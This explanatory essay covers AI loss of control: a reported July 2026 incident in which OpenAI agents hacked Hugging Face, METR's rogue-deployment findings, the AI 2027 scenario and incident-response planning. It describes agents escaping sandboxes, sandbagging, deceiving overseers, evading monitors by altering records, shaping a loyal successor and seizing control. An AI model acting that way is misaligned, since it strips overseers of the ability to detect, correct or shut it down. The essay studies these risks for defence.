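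On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its role, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this became necessary. The signatories later numbered nearly 1,400, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

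Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* shows that the statement opens with the automation of AI research, but the attack gave the idea more force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Some investors objected that the leading companies were talking about a slowdown to get rules that would protect them from competitors.

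Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its AI agents had also escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in December in its account of a Bloomberg report. Ethan Perez, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that however severe those incidents were, the company should "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". Platformer also mentions a UK AI Security Institute study in which every model tried to cheat on hacking tests at least some of the time. So the motive behind the attack is not unique to OpenAI's research model, although no other company has reported cooperation between agents on this scale.

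### Lawsuits and investigations

In August, a coalition of US states wrote to OpenAI demanding an explanation. The Iowa Attorney General's Office said the company's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe put the states at imminent risk. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August.

California had more influence over the company. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had helped clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. Bonta opened an investigation in September (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by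 building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). OpenAI's own report describes warnings from May to early July, which are likely to matter in that case.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission may have trouble applying the EU's AI Act to the July attack. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the kind of testing during which the attack happened. If they are right, the Act would not apply to a model like the one behind most of the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

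## Loss of control that begins inside an AI company

OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the July attack, so that failure began before the public could have used the model. Failures of this kind, in which AI agents gain unauthorised control inside the company that builds them, now get more attention than any other. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known description of one, came out more than a year before the attack. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose newest model secretly works against the company.

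### The timetable of "AI 2027"

OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that can do AI research, and from 2027 it keeps its best models for its own use. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure how much AI speeds up this research with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier counts only progress from better algorithms, which they think account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI improve only about five times as fast overall.

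| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, which helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, which OpenBrain retrains every day | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, which codes better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human | 50 |

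In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. Research speeds up only fourfold, because the company has limited computing power for experiments and extra programming helps less and less. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of normal algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after Agent-3.

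That pace is at the slow end of foom, but OpenBrain is never far ahead. China steals Agent-2 in February, and its leading company, DeepCent, is only two months behind when the crisis comes. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 much harder to predict than the years before it, and thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

### How OpenBrain catches Agent-4

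Training mostly rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks. It also rewards honesty, but only where someone can check Agent-4's statements. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance.

Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain has assigned it to design its successor, Agent-5. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company, so being replaced poses little threat to it.

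OpenBrain still uses Agent-3 to check Agent-4's work. Agent-3 discovers that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment research. Noise would normally make a model worse, so this suggests that Agent-4 has been putting effort into doing the work badly. Researchers also use probes to detect particular kinds of thought in the model's internal activity. The probes indicate that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover when its task gives it no reason to.

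None of this is conclusive, because the probes also give false alarms and nobody has caught Agent-4 in an undeniable act of sabotage. The safety team asks OpenBrain to stop using the model. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government responds by setting up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The safety team tells the committee that the whole project now depends on a model that may be misaligned. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is weak and that a pause could let China take the lead.

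OpenBrain has trouble getting better evidence partly because Agent-4 reasons in long lists of numbers, as Sable does. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their story would be considerably more optimistic if the AIs that first automate AI research still reasoned in readable English, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### One vote, two endings

The story has two endings, and in each the committee decides by six votes to four.

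In one ending, the committee lets OpenBrain keep using Agent-4. The company retrains it until the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 becomes more careful. By November it has built Agent-5, which is very good at office politics and ensures the committee sees only reassuring evidence. Agent-5 later advises senior officials and then the armed forces. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves their own aims. The AI they create to enforce it kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

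According to the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. That is three months after the safety team raises the alarm and about two and a half years before the killing starts.

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, so they have to message one another in English. OpenBrain also brings in outside experts, who question older copies of the model separately about its past research. The copies contradict each other, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The company then builds a weaker model that reasons in English. It makes research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

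The slowdown narrows OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To protect that lead, the President has OpenBrain take over most of its American rivals' computing power. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, only four months later than in the other ending, and this time the AI is aligned.

This ending needs a lot of luck. OpenBrain's researchers have to find an alignment method that works within a few months, and Agent-4, which had been running the company's cybersecurity, has to let people switch it off. A follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), questions whether the shutdown would be so easy. It also gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. Even if everything goes well, a committee of 10 to 20 people ends up controlling a superintelligent AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down was the better choice, but they don't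 recommend the rest of that ending as a plan.

### How the forecasts have turned out

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for these events, but that a later date was more likely than not. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since compared the scenario with actual events several times.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions for 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The results behind this average varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

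AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The top American companies turned out to be no more than about two months apart. A closer race would make it even harder for a company in OpenBrain's position to stop.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the story's pace. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate because it predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which apparently had not happened. The AI Futures Project also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own agents, although in the story OpenBrain is supposed to be safe from criminal gangs and disloyal employees by then.

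The authors' expectations have changed a lot in a short time. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought AI was as likely as not to automate coding by late 2029. By April he had moved this to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

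METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end AI's contribution would be much smaller.

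*AI 2027* has therefore predicted the direction of events well, at least until this autumn, though it placed them slightly too early. Its authors grade their own work, but they publish the individual predictions so that others can check them. The grading also can't yet test the most important part of the story, in which a model hides its aims and uses its job at the company to shape its successor.

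### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment at real companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, meaning that they had the necessary skills, they might try, and the companies' safeguards might not stop them. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reported that this was true at all four companies.

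An agent that will break rules to finish a task might take computers it isn't supposed to use, even if it doesn't want power. METR documented 44 incidents of agents cheating or overstepping, according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

METR found that agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust against security and monitoring. One that started in early 2026 would therefore probably have lasted only until the company seriously tried to find it. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

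METR's conclusion covers only what agents could have done. Each company could remove confidential information and could have left the study without the public finding out, but none could block the report. METR also omitted some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its conclusions. If these arrangements affected the findings, they probably made the companies look safer than they were.

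The July attack soon supported METR's main finding. It also raised doubts about how quickly a company could remove a rogue deployment, since OpenAI needed more than a week to find the last running version of a model that wasn't known to be hiding.

### From a hidden deployment to control of a state

Ajeya Cotra, one of the leaders of METR's study, described in August how a rogue deployment could end in a takeover. In her scenario, agents set up a hidden, lasting deployment, bring newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the systems that would detect it. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, so the agents gradually gain control of how it operates and how it builds future models. Governments and armed forces may also depend on these models by then, which could allow the agents to seize power by force.

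Cotra's six-month estimate applies only to the start of this sequence. She expected that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company. She did not predict that they would do it by then, and she gave no date for a takeover.

To set up such a deployment, agents need credentials, computing power that nobody misses, and a reason to stay hidden after their tasks are over. The July agents had the credentials and computing power for a while but made little effort to hide from people. Security staff could stop a deployment at this stage, and so could the people who track the company's chips, since a large group of agents uses a lot of computing power. Keeping agents off the internet would help during tests, but it would help less with agents that do the company's research, because they need access to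 its code and computers.

Weakening the monitoring would greatly improve the agents' chances of going undetected. If the company has a 10% chance each week of finding the deployment, the deployment has about a 6% chance of lasting six months. If the agents can reduce the weekly chance to 1%, perhaps by altering records, the deployment's chance of lasting that long rises to 77%. An outside auditor could prevent this by keeping separate records on computers the agents can't reach. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July.

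The agents would also have to win over newer models, which might have different aims and might report them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, has to solve this alignment problem before it can build a loyal successor. But agents may not need complete control over a new model's aims if they can persuade it to join them. In July, agents running on a second OpenAI model used what earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Researchers could interrupt this stage by training new models without help from the suspect ones, though that would be slow and expensive.

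Executives would willingly hand the company's work over to the agents because it makes research faster, so the agents wouldn't have to hack anything. Anthropic has already handed over part of its research in this way. A board could insist that people make certain decisions themselves, such as what the next model is for and who may change the monitoring. This would protect the company only if those people still understood the work well enough to disagree with the AI.

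Control of a state is the least certain part of Cotra's sequence. A government that bought AI from several developers and kept people in command of its weapons would be hard to capture through one company. It could also use one developer's AI to check another's, but this might not work. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI is the only one that realises what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone.

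The whole sequence is less likely than any one stage. If each of the five stages had an independent 50% chance of succeeding, the agents would complete all five about 3% of the time. With an 80% chance at each stage, they would complete all five about 33% of the time. But the stages are not independent, because agents that have disabled the monitoring are more likely to succeed at the later ones. This is a good reason to concentrate on the first two stages, when people can still trust their records and the company can still manage without the agents.

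### How the companies rate their own models

AI companies' own published assessments are generally more reassuring. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. When Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weak sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

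This is a large improvement, but companies run thousands of agents at a time. If 1,000 agents had similar opportunities and behaved as they did in the test, about 31 would take them. A properly built sandbox should give agents far fewer such opportunities.

The rating is also harder to trust because Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version considered this possibility in 96% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

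OpenAI and Google have reported similarly mixed results. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI said its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring, even in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading.

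These three assessments each cover a model that the company offers to customers. METR assessed whole companies, including models only their staff could use. A safety rating that a company publishes at release would have come too late for the July attack and would never have covered the research model that most of the agents ran on.

### Why catching a failure may not be enough

In both endings of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team notices that something is wrong with Agent-4 before it has done any irreversible harm. In one ending, humanity dies out because the committee keeps using Agent-4.

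Continuing after a warning sign can make the problem harder to see. In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 and loses its evidence of the problem, while the model keeps its aims and learns which behaviour gave it away. OpenAI made a milder version of this mistake when it restarted its hacking tests in July.

Shutting down a model also becomes more disruptive as a company relies on it more. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 for research and cybersecurity, so shutting it down would slow the company and, for a while, make it less secure. OpenBrain can manage without Agent-4 only because it still has Agent-3, an older model that is not actively working against the company. A real company could prepare by keeping an older model ready to take over and practising the switch.

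OpenBrain's leaders give competition as their reason for continuing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October meeting where AI safety researchers discussed whether companies face a prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each company does better by starting it, whatever the others do. Some attendees thought this was the wrong comparison.

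A simple example shows why they might be right. Suppose two companies each have a model that may be misaligned, and each model that stays in use has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. The risk is 36% if both companies continue, 20% if one stops, and zero if both stop. A company that expects its rival to continue would give up the race by stopping and only reduce the risk from 36% to 20%, so it may well continue. But if it knows that its rival will stop, it can remove the risk by stopping too, and even a selfish company might prefer that to winning. The companies would then not be in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each would stop if it were sure the other would.

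A company that pauses also has to decide when it can safely start again. At the meeting, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the list varied so much because people were imagining completely different outcomes. A committee with the same difficulty could easily restart too soon or give in to whoever was most impatient.

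Some of the people behind *AI 2027* now want governments to settle this before a company faces the choice. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes their proposal for a slowdown that the United States and China could both verify. One of them, Thomas Larsen, said the development of superintelligence should take perhaps a decade instead of one year. Such a slowdown would give a company time to find out why a model had misbehaved before building the next one, without being overtaken by a rival two months behind.

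## Whether a fast takeoff makes the first failure easier to stop

A slower takeoff would give people more time before the first serious failure, but it would also give AI more time to spread into hospitals, armies and power grids. A fast takeoff might therefore have one advantage. If a misaligned AI first goes wrong inside a single project, while everyone else can still manage without it, people may be able to switch it off.

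### The case for a failure in one place

A single project can run many copies of an AI, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027* with 300,000 copies of Agent-4. But one company controls all the computers they run on, so a few people can shut them down. In a slow takeoff, thousands of organisations might be running the same model, and some of them would refuse to stop or would not hear the warning.

People would also find it easier to give up an AI they had barely started using. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* made this point about AI that arrives soon, before robots are in every home and in the armed forces. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) The same reasoning applies to a takeoff that ends before AI has spread.

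A fast takeoff might also make people more careful beforehand. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project checked whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere alight, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, checked whether its particle collider could cause a catastrophe. Both decided it was safe to go ahead. In each case the danger would have begun at a known moment, so people knew when to check. Gradual progress has no such moment. The staff of a project facing one big step with a 20% chance of disaster would probably examine that step closely. If they made the same progress in 20 small steps, each with a 2% chance of disaster, they might approve every one without much thought, although the total risk would be about 33%.

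Nobody knows where the threshold for AI is, which weakens this last argument. Galvanic's engineers think they are giving Sable a mathematics test, and Byrnes expects his brain-like AI to seem useless until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. The AI may also run at more than one site. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. An unreleased model may run in fewer places, though.

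The point about dependence is more convincing. If nobody relies on an AI, switching it off disrupts little, and people can quickly decide to do it. But the company that built the AI may already rely on it, as OpenBrain does.

### Why most comparisons favour a slow takeoff

In an early essay on takeoff speeds, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a takeoff lasting years or decades would probably turn out better than one lasting months or less. In a slower takeoff, safety researchers would be able to study AI much like the kind they were worried about, which could make their work several times more valuable. The public might become as concerned about AI as about climate change, and the amount of safety work might grow hundreds of times larger. There would probably also be several advanced AIs controlled by different groups, so less would depend on any one of them.

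Together, the first two guesses imply perhaps a thousand times as much useful safety work. Even a far smaller gain would matter. But most of this work would go towards preventing failures, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think that a failure would be easier to stop in one laboratory than in thousands of companies.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should try to make takeoff slower but aim their research at fast takeoff, because so little other work would get done if takeoff were fast. They also suggested that an AI modelled on the brain might be preferable to a more transparent one, because it would be less able to improve itself quickly. Byrnes's scenario challenges this suggestion because his brain-like AI takes off quickly without redesigning itself.

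*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the thinking behind OpenAI's strategy. Sam Altman wrote that a slower takeoff would give people "more time to figure out empirically how to solve the safety problem". Developers could use each generation of AI to help align the next, and governments could write rules after seeing what the systems did.

The post adds that takeoff is more likely to be slow if AI arrives soon. Only a few companies would have to coordinate, and there would be fewer spare chips to use after a sudden discovery. If governments banned large training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, a company could use the whole stockpile when the ban ended, and its AI might improve in one jump.

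On this view, it can be worth giving up time now to gain time during takeoff. One commenter guessed that a pause that gained six months now would lose about three months during takeoff. Another thought that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten months beforehand. If both are right, the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of 30. It would be worthwhile only if a month during takeoff were worth less than two months now.

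Another commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can make AI arrive sooner, but if takeoff is fast anyway, they will have lost time to prepare and gained nothing.

The argument for slow takeoff most relevant to stopping a failure is that developers can learn by repairing weaker systems. When AI improves gradually, a developer can release a flawed system, see what goes wrong, and correct it while the system is still too weak to resist. By the time a stronger system fails, the developer has done this many times. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as companies give agents more to do. Though unpleasant, these incidents would give emergency teams regular practice. But repairs can also mislead people, because in the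 diffuse failures Christiano describes, each correction may hide the next problem.

### What people have to do to stop a failure

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to an AI outside human control into stages. People have to detect the problem, verify it, cut off the computers, networks or power the AI needs, and remove the cause before restoring what they cut off. Recovery comes after that.

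A fast takeoff would leave less time to close existing gaps in detection. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement among governments and companies on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold at which a problem becomes an emergency. They also warned that cutting an AI off may fail if it gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

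RAND, an American research organisation, used a two-hour exercise to test how people decide what to do once they have noticed something. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with about 50 players, a third of them current or former US officials. The players acted as the President's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind the attack. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computers worldwide.

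The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted its help to lock down networks if an AI had, and they could hardly do both. They also thought the government had no adequate plan for shutting down particular robots or infrastructure, and little ability to do it.

The week's delay was part of the script, so it is not evidence of how long it would take to identify a real attacker. But the players found steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. If a government authorised these steps in advance, it could take them before knowing who was to blame. In a failure confined to one laboratory, the staff would at least know whose AI it was.

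The next stage is to cut the AI off. Gruetzemacher describes three levels of response. At the lowest, people disrupt at most one data centre. At the next, they shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network. At the highest, they turn off power and production, which could leave billions of people without reliable food, water or medical care. Gruetzemacher expects few cases to involve only two or three data centres, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably reached many.

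RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) also examined ways to stop an AI that had already spread around the world, and found none that were reliable. Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space would damage electronics, but it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

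Shutting down the internet would also be very difficult. The United States might be able to switch off the root servers that help computers turn website names into numerical addresses, since nine of their 12 operators are based there. But many name lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though slower routes would remain. People would then have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

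Vermeer suggests that when people know where the AI is, cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better than using electromagnetic pulses. This supports the claim that a confined failure is easier to stop, because people have a workable way to turn off an AI at one site but no dependable way to remove one that has spread worldwide.

But cutting an AI off does not remove it. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When people appear to be lifting the restrictions, the program reassembles the AI, which has learned from its first attempt.

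Defenders might use other AIs to find and remove the hidden copies. Vermeer calls one such tool a "hunter/killer" AI. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only stolen computers. But it might need as much freedom as the rogue AI to compete with it, so people could lose control of it too. Defenders would be clearly better off in a slow takeoff, because they would probably have AIs nearly as capable as the one they were fighting, whereas in a foom they would have nothing close.

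### The worm of 1988

The internet had an emergency of this kind in 1988, without any AI. At about 5 p.m. US Eastern time on 2 November, a worm written by Robert Morris began spreading from a computer at Cornell University to others across the country. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The National Computer Security Center, a government body, later held a meeting to review the incident.

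By about 4 a.m. the worm had reached roughly 1,000 computers, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). If it started on one machine, it doubled about ten times in 11 hours, or once every 66 minutes. The whole internet had just over 60,000 computers, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), and the worm could run on only some of them.

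Staff at Stanford noticed the worm within four hours, but others took much longer to understand what was happening. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, found the next morning that his machines were too overloaded for him to read his email, which included a warning about the worm. He assumed it was a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. The centre that monitored the military part of the network saw nothing unusual, because computers there often went down.

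Even this much warning was partly luck. The worm was supposed to check whether another copy was already running, but one copy in seven skipped the check. Copies piled up until the computers slowed down or crashed. A worm that always checked might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Programmers at Berkeley published their first instructions for stopping the worm about 12 hours after its release. Their repair closed only one of the worm's ways in, and it soon reinfected machines that people had already fixed. That evening Berkeley sent out repairs for both of the faulty programs, but these repairs arrived corrupted, and many sites did not get them until the next day. By 6 p.m. on 4 November, about two days after its release, people had mostly got rid of the worm.

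The people fighting Robert Morris's worm might have stopped it sooner if they had not relied on the infected network to send out repairs. At 3:34 a.m. on the first night, someone Morris had telephoned posted a warning with instructions for stopping the worm, but overloaded machines delayed it by more than 24 hours. Some sites disconnected to protect themselves and then could not receive the repairs. Staff at Los Alamos, a government laboratory, heard conflicting advice and struggled to tell which fixes to trust. A review of the incident recommended a permanent response team, emergency telephone lines and a way to check who had written a repair.

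Preparation helped one army laboratory, which required every computer to defend itself and had only one or two infected machines. The worm could also have done more harm. It disrupted service for several days but damaged no files, as *The internet worm* notes.

The Morris worm could not change its methods, which made it much easier to stop. Purdue's staff found they could block it by creating a folder called "sh", because the worm needed that name for one of its files. One of its attacks worked on only one of the two types of computer it targeted, although a programmer could have written a version for the other type within hours. An AI could have written that version overnight, picked a new file name, and read people's emails about how to stop it.

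On the other hand, an AI would have trouble spreading as widely as the Morris worm did in 1988. The worm needed only a 99-line program to get started on a new machine. A leading AI model is an enormous file that runs on expensive chips, so most of the computers it broke into could not run it. Defenders are also better organised than they were in 1988, when they had to form a response team during the emergency.

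### Spread against response

Suppose an escaped AI's hold on computers doubles every d days, and people take T days to cut it off. In that time, its hold grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

If an AI doubles the number of computers it controls every day, it will control 32 times as many after five days. If it doubles the number every six hours, it will control about a million times as many. Spreading four times as fast therefore gives it more than 30,000 times as many computers by the end of the five days.

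The worm doubled even faster than that, but it never came close to growing a million-fold because suitable computers were limited and its own traffic slowed it down. An AI would also slow down as it ran out of chips it could use, so the formula gives an upper limit. It is most accurate in the early stages, when people have the best chance of stopping the spread.

The formula also shows how much extra time people have to stop a failure that starts in one place. An AI that starts on one computer needs only ten doublings to reach 1,000, which takes two and a half days at four doublings a day. The following examples use invented numbers to compare the two kinds of takeoff.

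| Failure | Computers at the start | Doubling time | Response time | Computers when people cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, no preparation | 1 | 6 hours | 5 days | About 1,000,000 |
| Fast takeoff, rapid cut-off | 1 | 6 hours | 12 hours | 4 |
| Fast takeoff, AI never leaves the site | 1 | None | 5 days | 1 |
| Slow takeoff, practised response | 1,000 | 1 day | 2 days | 4,000 |
| Slow takeoff, delayed decision | 1,000 | 1 day | 5 days | 32,000 |

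A fast takeoff produces both the best and the worst results in the table. A failure that starts in one place is easier to stop, but a slow response can lose that advantage within days.

If people can't cut off every copy at once, they have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. Let L be the average number of days a copy survives before someone removes it. If the AI keeps spreading at the same rate, the number of copies falls only when

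L < d / ln 2, or about 1.44d

People have to remove the average copy within about 35 hours if the number of copies doubles every day, and in less than nine hours if it doubles every six hours.

The case in which the AI never leaves the site is different. There is no outside spread, so people could take five days or fifty and still have only one site to shut down. But they can't assume that the AI will stay there. If it has a probability p of getting out each day, the chance that it has escaped after T days is

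1 − (1 − p)^T

If an AI has a 5% chance of escaping each day, its chance of escaping within five days is about 23%. At 50% a day, that rises to about 97%. A more capable AI would probably have a higher daily chance, so a five-day delay could be fairly safe with one model and disastrous with the next. The AI could also do serious damage without escaping, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.

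### When the claim holds

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents involving a hostile AI by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has established itself in infrastructure.

| | Hardly established | Widely established |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that could do harm but that people can deal with | A swarm of weak copies that are hard to clear because there are so many |
| More capable | A short period when the AI is dangerous but still depends on computers people can identify | A capable AI that resists control from many places at once |

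In a fast takeoff, the first failure would begin with a capable AI that has hardly established itself, whereas in a slow one it would more likely involve weaker AIs that are already in many places. A fast takeoff therefore makes the first failure easier to stop only if people can act in the short time before the capable AI spreads.

To stop the failure, defenders would have to notice it while the AI was still on computers they could identify. They would need records the AI can't alter and people ready to act on them. The July 2026 attack is not reassuring, because it faded mainly as a result of many agents shutting down, and nobody has established why they did.

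The people who noticed would also need permission to act immediately. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have systems that shut them down when readings become unsafe. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs like these mainly for accidents, which tend to end once people disconnect the systems involved. A hostile AI would adapt and work against the response, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps that stay in place until people have confirmed that the threat is gone. The most drastic measures, such as shutting down a country's power, are also poorly suited to automation because a false alarm could be catastrophic. At a single data centre, a company might lose only a few hours of work to a false alarm, so it could cut off a suspect model first and investigate afterwards. It could not do this if hospitals depended on the same computers.

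The cut-off would have to work even if the AI tried to prevent it. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the permissions it needs for its task, which should not include control over its own power supply or monitoring. Gruetzemacher adds that the system should disconnect by default if the cut-off mechanism is compromised. These measures may not be enough against an AI that can talk the staff out of using the switch or has already hidden a copy elsewhere. So the claim that a fast takeoff makes the first failure easier to stop is most plausible for an AI that has only begun to surpass people, and much less plausible for the superintelligence at the end of a foom.

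Finally, the model would have to stay off until people had found and removed the cause. Keeping it off would be easier if the company could manage without it, and if no rival were about to build a similar one.

A slow takeoff would let people practice responding to real incidents, but in a fast one they would have to rely on drills. Some governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A company could also stage an unannounced escape with a harmless model and time how long its staff took to notice the copy, decide what to do and cut it off. If that took five days, the company would have little reason to think it could stop a real AI that doubled the number of computers it controlled every six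 hours.
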